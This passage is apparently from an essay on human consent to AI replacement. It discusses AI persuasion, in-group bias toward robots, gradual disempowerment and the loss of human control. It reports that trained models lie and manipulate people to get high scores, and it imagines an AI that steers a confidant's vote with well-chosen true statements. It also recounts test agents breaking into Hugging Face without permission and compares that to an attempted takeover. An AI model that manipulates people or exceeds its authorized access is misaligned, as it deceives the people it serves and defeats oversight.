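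A vote wouldn't make replacement by AI unthreatening. People accept losing elections partly because they can try again in a few years. If 90% of the world voted for a permanent transfer of power, the other 800 million people would never get another chance. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after such a transfer, or where most people's consent to it would come from.

Future people can't vote, which matters only if there will be any. If humanity dwindles because everyone freely chooses not to have children, no later humans will exist to object. Sidelining is worse in this respect, because humans live on under AI rule and each new generation inherits an arrangement it never agreed to.

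Parents have the authority to make decisions for their children only until the children grow up. A bargain with AI could follow the same rule if each generation had to renew it and could cancel it. People alive now could then agree to a trial on behalf of their descendants, but not to anything that can't be undone.

Persuasion by AI could spoil even a carefully organised decision. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, count politics and persuasion among the areas where AIs might have an advantage over humans. They also warn that current training methods produce models that increasingly lie and manipulate people to get high scores. But an AI could persuade people without lying. Suppose a woman has confided in the same AI for ten years. It could tell her only true things, chosen and timed to make her vote for its side, and no human opponent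 would know her well enough to be as persuasive.

One safeguard would be to have equally capable AIs argue both sides, though this fails if they all want the same outcome. Another would be to decide before AIs are persuasive enough to talk people into consenting, but people would then know much less about what they were agreeing to.

Shulman and Bostrom face the same difficulty with the roles reversed, since humans would design the digital minds they describe to support human privileges. They ask how we would feel about engineering children's preferences in this way, and see a moral worry. But they think digital minds differ from children, because programmers have to give them some preferences and might be able to do so without causing inner conflict. That argument wouldn't justify an AI shaping our preferences, because we already have some.

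### Whether people could come to see AIs as "us"

AIs might change people's minds dishonestly, but they might also do it by being good company. The social psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the common in-group identity model, in which people who come to see two groups as one extend to the former outsiders the favouritism they already show their own side. In an early experiment, Gaertner and his colleagues formed small groups in a laboratory and then encouraged some of them to see themselves as a single group. Bias fell, mainly because participants came to like the former outsiders more.

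Group loyalty seems to extend to robots as well. Fraune, Šabanović and Smith (2017) found that people favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other team, even though the robots shared no history or biology with anyone. This suggests that the distinction between humans and machines isn't always the one that matters most to people.

Favouring a robot teammate is still very different from accepting an AI successor. Joining a team with a robot doesn't take away anyone's vote or their chance of having grandchildren. Teams in an experiment also share a goal, which humans and their successors might not. People who value what makes their group distinct may resist being absorbed into a larger one, as we would expect from research on collective angst. They might find it easier to accept AIs as partners if they could still think of themselves as human within the larger group.

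The result also has an unpleasant side, because someone who favours her own team's robots over the other team's humans could favour her own country's AI over foreigners. Accepting machines into the in-group doesn't necessarily make its members kinder to outsiders.

Tajfel's schoolboys became loyal to groups based only on a made-up preference for certain paintings. If group feeling is that easy to create, a company could create it by giving its AI a friendly name and teaching it to say "we". Customers would feel real affection for the AI, but their affection would not be evidence of how it would behave.

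### Feeling safe and being safe

People could lose control of their future without feeling attacked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AIs take over these functions, the institutions have less reason to respond to what humans want.

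The changes can also reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to lose by ignoring voters, and those companies can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone intending the result. People might even grow richer for a while as their share of influence shrank. By the time they noticed they needed something the system no longer provided, they might have no way to insist on it.

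So slow change, which makes replacement less frightening, can also make it harder to notice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a way to check that doesn't rely on how people feel. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists four requirements:

- People can set goals and change them.
- They can find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on it.
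- They have enough power and flexibility to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and systems they rely on have goals that fit well enough with their own.

People in a town where an AI manages the hospital, the food supply and the news could all be content and still have lost some control. They would have lost it if, after voting to run the hospital themselves, they couldn't find out how it works or the AI wouldn't let them take over. The paper argues that this can happen with AI far below superintelligence, and even when AI hasn't gained control itself, because disruption alone can stop people from achieving their goals.

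There are also more immediate reasons for caution. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face without permission. Christiano argues that the attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents weren't trying to take over. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly even. This is one researcher's judgement, and he hopes that people will do better, but people who have grown fond of their AI colleagues have as much reason to take it seriously as people who find them creepy.
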